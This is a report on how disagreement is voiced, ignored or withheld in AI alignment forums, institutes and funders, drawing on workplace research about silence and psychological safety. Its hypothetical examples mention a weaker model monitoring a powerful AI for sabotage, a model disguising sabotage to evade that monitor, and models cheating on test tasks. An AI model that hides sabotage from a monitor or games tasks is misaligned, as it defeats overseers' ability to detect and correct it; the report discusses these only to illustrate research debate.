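# Discourse norms and suppressed dissent in AI risk research communities

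## What are these communities, and what counts as suppressed dissent?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Since the early 2000s, a loose community of researchers has argued that failing at it could be catastrophic. They have done much of this arguing outside universities, on a few public web forums, in small non-profit institutes, and in safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some participants and outsiders complain that disagreement goes unheard in these places or that people lose standing for disagreeing. The complaint comes both from people who think the risk is exaggerated and from people who think it is worse than their colleagues admit.

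### Forums, institutes and companies

LessWrong, the oldest of the forums, dates from 2009 and originally focused on rationality, or habits of clear reasoning. Its core readings run to more than half a million words. Most are essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for researchers. According to the team's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), some 50 to 100 members could post there without review, and a job in alignment did not guarantee membership. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator compared members to curators more than authors, because each member can promote other people's posts to the site. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can join the discussion, subject to moderation.

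The Effective Altruism Forum serves a wider movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI among the most important causes. The forum's online team once had a budget of about $2 million a year, according to the thread *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?* The team had grown partly with money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later failed.

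People move easily between these forums, the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and then co-founded a non-profit, Resolution. He also advises the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, and has profiles on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Resolution got $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field. The foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

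Prominent forum writers now also help award grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, launched a grant platform called Lightcone Commons in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, among its fifteen evaluators, and puts the expected size of the first round at about $45 million. So a newcomer who criticises a well-known poster may be criticising someone who will later read her grant application.

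These groups also share ideas. The four introductions to the field that the Alignment Forum recommended in 2021 were all series of forum posts, by authors from MIRI, DeepMind and the non-profit Alignment Research Center. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by outside scholars in *First Monday*, treats the overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It traces this community through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These ties do not establish how far the members agree with one another.

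### Why forum posts matter

Much alignment work appeared on the forums before it was peer reviewed, or was never peer reviewed at all. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public material, because so much of it was in private conversations with a few core researchers. Lightcone has an interest in saying this, but the forums did let strangers read and object to a great deal of this thinking.

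Researchers have several reasons for staying there. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, quotes the head of the institute Apollo Research as saying that even fast conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. It also relays three explanations that David Krueger, an AI professor, collected from researchers outside academia: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to.

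*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that three topics made up 72% of them: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training. The catastrophic risks that the field talks about in public were almost absent. An earlier review of peer-reviewed work, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It listed this as a limitation because the two sites are "central platforms" for some communities. Most arguments about catastrophe are on the forums, so anyone looking for suppressed ones has to look there.

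*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded, so it would be a mistake to assume that formal papers meet a standard of rigor that forum posts don't.

Participants think errors here are serious because misaligned AI may be, in the words of the Alignment Forum's FAQ, "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen", and because many of them expect very powerful systems within a decade, which leaves little time to correct a wrong idea. If they are mistaken about the danger, that error is also serious, because a billion dollars a year and many careers are going to the wrong problem.

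### Voice, silence and dissent

Most research on speaking up comes from the study of workplaces. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) described voice as expressing ideas, information and opinions about how to improve work, and silence as withholding them. In this report, voice means choosing to raise a concern, correction or idea meant to improve things, and silence means withholding a relevant concern or idea that one has. Someone with nothing to say is not silent in this sense, so a thread without objections is not by itself evidence that anyone withheld one.

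Dissent is narrower than voice. It is open disagreement with a group's dominant view, so what counts as dissent depends on the group. Examples include saying "the danger is overstated" on a forum where most regulars expect catastrophe, or "this plan will fail" in a company whose leaders trust their own safety plan.

Workplace definitions of voice only partly apply to these communities. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defined upward voice as communication to somebody in a higher position, and Morrison's 2022 follow-up excluded voice aimed only at peers. A forum has no line managers, but it does have people who evaluate grants, run institutes and promote posts, and a junior researcher who objects to one of them is effectively speaking upward. The workplace findings fit an objection from one established researcher to another much less well.

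Tone norms and rigour norms both affect who speaks. A tone norm is a shared expectation about how politely or bluntly people should disagree, and a rigour norm is one about how much definition, evidence and argument a claim needs before anyone takes it seriously. The Alignment Journal has a strict rigour norm, requiring conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong". LessWrong's is milder. Its moderators wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (April 2023) that newcomers whose first attempt at writing about AI fell short should do about 16 hours of background reading, then think for four hours about one open question before trying again. Rigour norms keep out a lot of muddled thinking, but they can also keep out a sound worry that nobody has yet made precise.

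### Three fates of an objection

Some ideas that don't win people over at once are never voiced, while others are voiced and then challenged or ignored. A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter.

A well-known researcher proposes to keep a powerful AI model in check by having a weaker model read everything it produces and flag sabotage. To test this, he plants 200 acts of sabotage written by people, and the checker catches 190. A junior researcher sees that a model trying to avoid detection might write sabotage quite unlike what people write, so the real catch rate could be far below 95%.

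Suppose she drafts a comment, remembers that the proposer will be evaluating her grant application next month, and deletes it. Readers see a proposal with some warm replies and no objection to the test. They would see the same page if she had deleted the comment because she noticed that an appendix already dealt with her point, or if nobody had noticed the weakness.

Now suppose she posts it. The proposer replies rather curtly the next day that he has run a second test, in which another model wrote the 200 cases under instructions to hide its sabotage. The checker caught 180. She may not have enjoyed the exchange, but her objection was heard. It lowered the result by five percentage points, and the two can now argue about whether a model acting under instructions is a fair stand-in for one with its own reasons to hide.

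Or she posts it and nobody answers. The proposal circulates with the 95% figure, and a year later people cite the figure as settled. Nobody can tell from the thread whether readers thought her point was obvious, were distracted by a big model release that day, or whether several of them agreed with her but did not want to be seen siding against the proposer.

### Suppression and ordinary filtering

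Suppressed dissent is disagreement that people withhold, remove or leave unanswered for reasons other than its merits. A critical comment that its writer deletes for fear of losing a grant qualifies. It is also an example of self-censorship, which means staying silent because you expect that speaking would hurt your social standing, career or funding. A comment that receives a curt rebuttal does not qualify, because someone answered its point. A comment that receives no answer might qualify, depending on why nobody replied.

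Every serious venue rejects some submissions, and most of those deserve it. They may be wrong, badly argued, or answered years ago. LessWrong's moderators drafted a list of reasons for rejecting posts, which includes ignoring well-known replies, reasoning poorly, being hard to read, saying very little, and being rude. They admitted that rejecting criticism carries "obvious hazards of groupthink", and wrote that they try hard not to reject a post merely because they disagree with it.

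In the drafts, the moderator also criticized posts on both sides of the argument about AI risk. He wrote that posts claiming alignment is doomed tended to be badly argued, though he did not strongly disagree with them. The answer to newcomers who called AI risk a silly worry was that the site had heard this many times and that they needed to engage with the detailed arguments. As written, the policy filters posts by the quality of their arguments, but its wording cannot show whether moderators apply it evenly.

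Suppressed dissent and ordinary moderation are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Issue with AI alignment*, an author whose account was banned during an attempt to publish an alignment idea took the ban as a sign of gatekeeping. It may have been, but the author would have had much the same experience if a moderator had applied the rules above in good faith to a weak post.

Funding complicates this further. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety, withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Wentworth plainly lost support because of what he said, but this would count as suppressed dissent only if he was disagreeing with a dominant view and the fund was punishing him for that disagreement.

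The best way to tell suppression from filtering is to check whether equally weak posts get through when they support the dominant view. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk of its downsides. This is one anonymous person's account of one company, but someone with access to the reviewers' decisions could check it. On a forum where most people fear AI, the equivalent check is whether weak posts warning about AI get through more easily than equally weak posts playing down the risk.

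Readers can also check a claim that an objection was "already answered" by finding the earlier answer and seeing whether it meets the objection. If rejected posts are public, readers who don't know the author or the moderators' verdict can grade them for quality. In 2023, LessWrong's moderators planned to make rejected material public for this kind of audit. If a rejected idea turns out to be right, rejecting it was an error, but that is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems because honest reviewers often make errors.

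An unanswered objection is weak evidence of hostility to what it said if comparable posts also usually go unanswered, and they probably go unanswered very often. The founders of the Alignment Journal, explaining in 2026 why the field needed a journal, wrote that informal venues such as the Alignment Forum often lack "deep expert review for anything but the very most popular work". Neglect still does damage, because a good objection can't correct mistakes if nobody reads it.

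Silence is the hardest form of suppressed dissent to study because it leaves no record. Researchers have to ask people, preferably anonymously, what they held back and why, or compare what the same people say in private and in public. A survey of current members will miss those who gave up and left. Guessing at motives is also risky. Van Dyne and colleagues argued that observers misread people's reasons for staying silent more often than their reasons for speaking up.

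A forum can be full of argument while a junior researcher still withholds an objection, so the number of critical posts does not show how much members are holding back. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier workplace studies and found an average correlation between voice and silence of only about −0.15, which means that how much people speak up accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. Voice was more closely associated with the belief that speaking up would have some effect, while silence was more closely associated with a lack of psychological safety (the shared belief that one can object or admit an error without being punished).

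## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

Most research on this question is about employees who notice a problem at work and don't tell anyone who could fix it. The two common explanations are that some employees fear the consequences of speaking up and others think it would change nothing. A forum or institute that promises not to punish critics therefore does little to encourage people who believe nobody is listening.

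### Leaving, speaking up and putting up with it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Members who feel loyal to the organisation are slower to leave. Hirschman argued that where leaving is easy, people tend to leave instead of complaining, and the organisation loses the members who would have told it what was wrong.

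Hirschman's scheme has no separate category for silence. *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) connects it to both exit and loyalty: employees with no way to be heard may leave, or they may stay out of loyalty and suffer quietly in the hope that things improve. Hirschman also defined voice more broadly than most workplace researchers now do. According to *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), he included appeals to a higher authority and protests meant to mobilise public opinion, while later definitions kept only what people say to others inside the organisation. A critical forum post would count as voice under Hirschman's definition, but most later studies are about remarks to a boss or a colleague.

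### Fear of the boss and of everyone else

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why almost everyone in some organisations keeps quiet about problems that many of them can see. *Sounds of Silence*, their short version of the argument, traces the silence to managers' fear of bad news, especially from subordinates, and to three unspoken beliefs: that employees only look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think like this don't ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Employees then talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

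That shared conclusion can be wrong. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, the story spreads, and soon everyone believes that the company punishes critics. The withdrawn grant recommendation to John Wentworth could have a similar effect on applicants who know nothing else about the case. Managers may take the silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken's account is a theory, which their paper did not test.

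Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common unspoken topic was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%).

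Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damage to their relationships, ten thought speaking up would be futile, nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion, and eight did not want to harm somebody else. Each count is only one higher than the next, so the order means very little.

In the interviews, respondents expected to lose credibility if they were labeled negatively. Colleagues would then leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating, and they would no longer be able to do their jobs well. An investment banker explained that "your power comes from whether people see you as agreeable". Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

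The 85% figure comes from students who volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, and it counts anyone who had held back even once. It is therefore not an estimate for employees in general.

### Resignation, good intentions and habit

In the same year, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero sorted silence into three types by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from having given up, and defensive silence comes from fear. Prosocial silence is meant to protect other people or the organisation, as when an employee keeps quiet to spare a colleague embarrassment.

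People stay silent for different reasons that outsiders can't tell apart. A safety researcher might not mention a flaw in a colleague's work because her last three comments went unanswered, because the colleague evaluates grants, or because describing the flaw would help someone exploit it. Protection from reprisals would help only if she is worried about funding, and if she is worried about misuse, she may be right to keep quiet.

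People can also hold back without weighing anything up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies, beginning with interviews in a large corporation, and identified five beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
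- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Measuring these beliefs improved predictions of who stays silent. People often don't experience the beliefs as fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". This may help explain why, in a 33-country result reported in Morrison's follow-up review, cultures that accept steep hierarchies had more resigned and prosocial silence but no more fearful silence.

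The belief that people need data or a solution before they raise a problem closely resembles a norm of rigour. On a forum whose members value precision, a reader with a half-formed worry may drop it before anyone can reject it.

The evidence for these beliefs comes largely from employees' self-reports. Asking supervisors instead would not solve the problem, since they can't see what an employee decides not to say.

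### Fear or futility?

In simple surveys, similar numbers of people attribute their silence to futility and to fear. When Detert, Burris and Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees, more than 25% said they withheld feedback on routine problems to avoid wasting their time, and about 20% said they withheld suggestions about ordinary problems for fear of consequences. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time* cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear.

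*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan) suggests that people speak up less mainly because they think it is futile, and withhold their views mainly because they are afraid. The 162 papers it reviewed covered more than 50,000 respondents on voice and about 12,500 on silence, and showed a wide gap between the two predictors, perceived impact (futility) and psychological safety (fear).

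| | Share of predicted variation due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variation the statistical model could predict, which may be a small part of all the variation between people. They indicate which belief matters more, but not how much either matters.

Sherf and colleagues argue that people speak up to achieve something good and stay silent to avoid harm, and that separate motivational systems govern the two. The distinction applies to patterns across many issues, since on any single issue a person either speaks or doesn't. Someone can raise a dozen small matters in a month and still hide the one that frightens her.

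They also questioned a group of employees repeatedly over six months. Beliefs about impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later beliefs. This makes it less likely that people first fall silent and then invent a fear to explain it. Something else could still be driving both the beliefs and the behavior, and the best way to rule that out is to change people's beliefs and see what they do.

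In *Voice in the Void*, Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sense of futility makes people stay silent. They asked 339 students, online, for suggestions on four aspects of university life. After each round, one group read that the experimenters had kept their ideas, another read that the experimenters had rejected them, and a third was only told to go on to the next topic. The researchers assigned these messages at random, regardless of what the students had written. They then offered an optional fifth topic, and students whose ideas had been rejected four times were more likely to decline it. The result was the same with 315 American retail workers. The effects were fairly small (0.23 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), but participants had only seen a few impersonal messages on a screen.

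### How firm is the evidence?

Morrison's review covers 158 papers published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. The best-supported conclusion is that silence is more than the absence of speaking up, so an intervention that gets people to speak up more need not reduce silence. Researchers also now distinguish warnings from suggestions. Pointing out a problem tends to make the speaker anxious, while offering an idea tends to make her proud. Supervisors give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when low-status employees do it more often.

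Advice on what to do about silence is much less well supported. Studies of leadership have found so many conditions and exceptions that Morrison found it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders". In one study, employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but still held back things that might disturb the group's harmony.

Much of the evidence on motives comes from employees' self-reports, often collected in a single questionnaire. Someone having a bad month may report both more fear and more silence, which makes the link between them look stronger than it is. Andrieu and colleagues point out that experiments are scarce, and Nieberle and Fladerer criticize studies for often being unclear about who rated the speaking up and whom it was directed at. It is well established that frightened employees report more silence, but far less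 certain how much of that silence would end if the fear did.

Nechanska and colleagues object, more basically, that this research assumes employees and managers want the same things, and so treats silence as a fault in communication. Employees may instead stay quiet because their interests differ from their employer's and the employer has more power. Nechanska and colleagues also point out that managers who seem willing to listen may still not share any decisions. A funder that welcomes criticism on a forum, thanks the critic and then makes the same grants would be an example.

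### The speaker's sum

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-value calculation. That calculation can favor silence even when speaking up would help the group. As a made-up example, suppose a correction would bring a field of 50 people 100 units of benefit, shared equally, and has a 20% chance of being accepted. The speaker also runs a 10% risk of losing 5 units of standing or funding. The speaker's expected gain is then 0.4 units and the expected loss is 0.5, so the speaker does better by staying silent, while the field misses an expected gain of 20 units.

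- The field's expected gain is 0.20 × 100 = 20.
- The speaker's own share of that is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4.
- Her expected loss is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5.

A speaker who cares only about her own interests is 0.1 units worse off if she speaks, so she stays silent, and the field loses an expected 20 units.

Small changes would reverse her decision. She would speak if the chance of acceptance rose above 25%, the risk of punishment fell below 8%, or an accepted correction earned her more than half a unit of personal credit. In this calculation, a higher chance of acceptance can substitute for a lower risk of punishment, but Sherf and colleagues' results suggest that real people don't treat the two as fully interchangeable.

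She will also speak if she cares even slightly about her colleagues. If she values a unit that goes to them at just 1% of a unit of her own, their expected 19.6 units add 0.196 to her expected benefit from speaking, which is enough to change her decision. Many people in AI safety say they do the work for the sake of others, so a risk this small can't explain much silence among them. Those who stay silent must think the personal risk is far larger, see almost no chance of success, or expect somebody else to speak. If ten people have noticed the flaw, each can hope that one of the other nine will take the risk.

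People may also stay silent out of fear, without weighing the risks. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, and so overestimate the danger of speaking up.

The example assumes that staying silent does the speaker no harm, which may be wrong. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* pooled 84 studies and found that people who withheld more and spoke up less were more burnt out (a correlation of 0.36), though exhaustion may cause the silence rather than result from it. The example also assumes that hearing a correction takes none of the listeners' time. If each of the 50 people spent 0.4 units' worth of time checking it, that would use up the entire expected gain of 20. A norm that discourages hasty objections can therefore be worth having, even though it will sometimes discourage a good one.

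### From offices to forums

Most of Detert and Edmondson's five beliefs are about supervisors, so on a forum they matter only when a reader has power over the writer's job or grant. But the fears described in the MBA interviews, of being labelled and of damaging relationships, can arise among peers, so they should apply on a forum too. Nieberle and Fladerer note that co-workers as well as managers may disparage or ostracise people who speak up. Differences in status should also still matter. Three studies by Morrison, See and Pan, summarised by NYU Stern, linked silence to feeling less powerful than others at work. The effect was much weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. A newcomer to a forum may feel just as powerless next to a famous poster, and often nobody there is responsible for reassuring her that her input is welcome.

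The effect of futility is the safest finding to apply to AI risk forums, because Andrieu and colleagues' participants dealt online with strangers who had no power over their careers. Participants who received no verdict on their ideas were at least as willing to continue as those whose ideas were always accepted, which is encouraging for forums, where many comments get no reply. But those without a verdict tended to believe that their suggestions had counted, and a commenter who has gone a year without replies while others get them is unlikely to believe that.

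Leaving a forum is easy, so by Hirschman's reasoning discouraged members should mostly leave without complaint. Something like this happened in the student experiment. Just over 400 students started in each of the two groups that got verdicts. The final sample included 133 of those who were always accepted but only 86 of those who were always rejected, mainly because more of the rejected students quit. On a forum, nobody sees this happen, because a member can stop posting and keep reading. The people who still post are disproportionately those whose ideas did well, and they may look more united than the membership ever was.

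Leaving the field is much harder than leaving a forum, because it can mean giving up a career, a circle of friends and a cause. Studies that Nechanska and colleagues review suggest that strong attachment to an organisation can lead people to offer more ideas for improving it, but also to withhold views that would disturb it. People who think their work could prevent a catastrophe probably feel both pressures.

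Forum criticism is also public. Managers are often less receptive to ideas that employees raise in front of others than to ideas they hear in private, according to research described in Lab Manager. Forum posters have similar reasons to resist public criticism. But a critic on a forum doesn't have to convince the poster, because any other reader can take up the point. An audience increases both the possible embarrassment and the possible impact, and workplace research can't show which matters more.

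Workplace research has found that people learn caution by watching others. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns". The effect is probably stronger on a public forum, where thousands of readers can see a critic get a savage reply, than in an office, where a few colleagues might. Forum readers can equally see an author thank a critic.

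These studies cover remarks to a boss, which usually leave no searchable record, so they offer little guidance on the effects of a permanent one. A label should be harder to shake off when a funder can find the clumsy comment behind it five years later. If the possible loss in the worked example doubles to 10 units, a self-interested speaker needs a 50% chance of acceptance before she posts. But a permanent record also preserves an ignored objection, so its author can claim credit if it turns out to be right. Writing under a pseudonym reduces the risk but also gives up some of that credit.

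It is harder to tell whether Sherf and colleagues' distinction between fear and futility applies to forums. It comes from research on employees, most of whom have to return to work the next day whether or not they spoke up. On a forum, a member who is afraid to speak and one who thinks it would be futile can both close the page, and their silence looks the same. Surveys of forum users would need to ask about the two motives separately.

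## Does psychological safety produce candour without lowering standards?

Psychological safety is the best-known remedy for silence caused by fear. The worry, especially in a research community, is that people will make more bad arguments if nobody suffers for making them.

### What the survey asks

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In her questionnaire, team members rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One statement is "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and another, which counts against safety, is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you".

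A team has psychological safety in this sense only if its members give similar answers. They did in Edmondson's sample, where the team someone belonged to accounted for about 39% of the variation in safety scores but only 3% of the variation in how motivated people felt.

Psychological safety differs from closeness, since members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreeing in order to stay close. It also differs from trust. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) explains that trust is about whether I give you the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is about whether I expect you to give it to me.

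### Better wards, more reported errors

The idea of psychological safety owes much to an unexpected result in Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected hospital units with good leaders and good working relationships to make fewer drug errors. For six months, investigators at two teaching hospitals looked for errors in eight units by reviewing charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. Staff also filled in a survey about their unit. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the units with better-rated managers had more of them (a correlation of 0.74).

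Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Errors found only through voluntary reports correlated strongly with good management (0.79). For errors that chart reviewers also found, the correlation was only 0.31, which could easily be chance with eight units.

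Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson had no way to measure how many errors people really made. The well-run units may have made fewer errors, more, or about the same number.

Error reports can be misleading. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors in a month and reports 18 of them, while another, whose staff are more fearful, makes 40 and reports 10. The second ward will look safer in the reports even though it makes twice as many errors. If it then gets a better manager, its reports may double even as its patients become safer.

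The number of complaints about suppressed dissent is similarly hard to interpret. A forum whose members often complain about the treatment of critics may be freer than one where nobody dares to complain, but more complaints can also mean that critics are treated worse. Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* found that well-organised nursing units with trusted leaders reported fewer medication errors, so even in hospitals, better conditions can either raise or lower the number of reports.

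The chart reviewers suggest a better measure. A forum could pay a few experts to list the serious flaws in a random sample of posts, then check how many of those flaws commenters had already pointed out. A low share would show that flaws were going unmentioned, but not whether readers were afraid, were busy or hadn't noticed them.

### Do safe teams do better work?

In a 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer and asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team. Teams that felt safer reported more "learning behaviour", such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, or 0.60 when the managers rated the learning. Safety also correlated at 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance, but this link largely disappeared once Edmondson accounted for learning behaviour. This suggests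 that safety improves work only when people use it to find out what they are getting wrong.

Two product development teams illustrate the difference. Members of one spoke to more than a hundred customers and adjusted the project's goal as a result. In the other, some members worried about "getting their hands slapped" by management if they questioned the assignment. That team would work out one solution in detail before getting any feedback, then abandon it and start on another.

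Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so perhaps success made the teams feel safe. Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. These are their average correlations with psychological safety, after correcting for unreliable measurement:

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
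| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | too few studies |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that differences in psychological safety account for about 10% of the variation in how much people speak up. The link with individual creativity is even weaker, which is a reason to doubt that a friendlier forum would produce many more original ideas about alignment.

The performance figure for individuals is shaky. It was 0.40 when somebody judged the performance but only 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as results on a course. It was also 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have been favouring the impressive results. (The group studies showed no significant difference on either count.)

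Much of the research is also prone to common-source bias, because the same person rates both safety and its supposed effects. Only 13% of the correlations Frazier and colleagues collected were based on ratings from different sources. Correlations averaged 27% higher when the same person gave both ratings at the same time than when different people gave them at different times. The correlations were still moderate in the better designs, so the bias doesn't fully explain them.

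Newer reviews have not found much stronger evidence. In *Psychological safety*, Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024) assessed 89 workplace studies and called their overall quality "rather low". Most were one-off surveys, and only eight earned one of the top three grades for reliability as evidence of cause and effect. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which relied on self-report rather than observed behaviour. People who feel safe say they speak up and learn more, but it is much less certain how much making people feel safer would improve an organisation's work.

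### Warnings depend on safety more than suggestions do

Liang, Farh and Farh (2012), in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, distinguished promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points out harmful practices or incidents. They surveyed 239 employees in two waves and had supervisors report how much each employee spoke up, which avoids the bias that can arise when employees report both their attitudes and their behaviour. Psychological safety was the strongest predictor of later prohibitive voice, while promotive voice depended more on whether employees felt obliged to bring about constructive change.

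This makes sense, because a warning usually implies that someone made a mistake. Morrison also highlighted the result in her 2014 review. A more recent survey of over 650 nurses and nurse managers, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023), also linked speaking up about errors to psychological safety and to leaders who invite input.

Many people who work on AI risk feel a strong obligation to help. If Liang and colleagues' result applies to them, they should offer plenty of research proposals whether or not they feel safe, but those who don't feel safe may still hesitate to say that a colleague's safety test doesn't work. An institute could therefore get many new ideas while hearing very few objections to its existing work.

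Feelings of safety can also change quickly. Frazier and colleagues note that in the same study, employees' safety scores correlated only 0.27 with their scores six weeks later. A survey taken at an institute just before a public row or layoffs might therefore be out of date within weeks.

### Safety and standards

Edmondson has spent years arguing against the idea that psychological safety means going easy on people, which she calls "a very sticky misperception" in *Do this, not that*. In strategy+business' *How fearless organizations succeed*, she writes that leaders need to build psychological safety and also set high standards. Her two-by-two matrix treats safety and standards as separate dimensions.

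Imagine a weekly alignment seminar. The speaker has a training method that is supposed to stop AI models from cheating on tasks, and reports that it worked on 30 test tasks. A student notices that 12 of the 30 were also in the training data, so the model may simply have memorised how to behave on them. What happens next depends on the seminar:

| | Low standards | High standards |
|---|---|---|
| **High safety** | **Comfort.** The student mentions the overlap. The speaker thanks her, everyone agrees that it's interesting, and the paper goes out unchanged. | **Learning.** The student mentions the overlap. The speaker reruns the test on the other 18 tasks before claiming anything. |
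| **Low safety** | **Apathy.** The student says nothing, because the speaker would resent it and nobody would check anyway. | **Anxiety.** The group regularly tears weak work apart. The student isn't certain she is right, so she keeps quiet, and the speaker doesn't mention a run that failed. |

Members and speakers in the anxious seminar have the most reason to hide mistakes, even though their hard questions and careful preparation may make it look the most rigorous to a visitor. Standards in the comfortable seminar could fall further if high achievers leave such places for more challenging ones, as Volaris Group's *How Psychological Safety at Work Spurs Innovation and Growth* predicts.

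The matrix shows that safety and high standards can go together in principle, but not that they usually do or that more safety is always better. Some evidence suggests otherwise. *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* uses more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 New York City public schools over three years. Schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance targets, while schools whose staff felt more accountable were more likely to. The best combination was relatively low safety with relatively high accountability, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that without accountability, people may use their freedom to complain about things that don't affect the work. However, even the "low" schools were not very low on safety, so the study is weak evidence about places where people are really afraid.

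Across five studies in *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that moderate psychological safety was associated with better performance of core duties, but that performance declined at high levels. The decline was smaller where colleagues held one another accountable. The researchers attribute the decline to routine tasks, on which experimenting does little good. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli gave the example of a nurse administering medicine, who should follow the protocol exactly the same way every time.

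According to a critical summary of *The Limits of Psychological Safety* on a website devoted to the subject, nursing is hardly routine, and the downturns were very small, rested on sparse data and conflicted with some of the paper's own models. The decline at high levels of psychological safety is therefore much less certain than the diminishing returns. Edmondson predicted in 1999 that learning behaviour would matter less on tightly specified tasks, such as assembly-line work.

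The nursing example also mixes up the freedom to depart from procedure with the freedom to report mistakes. A hospital can forbid nurses to improvise with drugs and still want them to report every mistake at once. Similarly, an AI company's staff should follow the containment procedure exactly when they handle a dangerous model, and anyone who breaks it by accident should feel able to say so within minutes.

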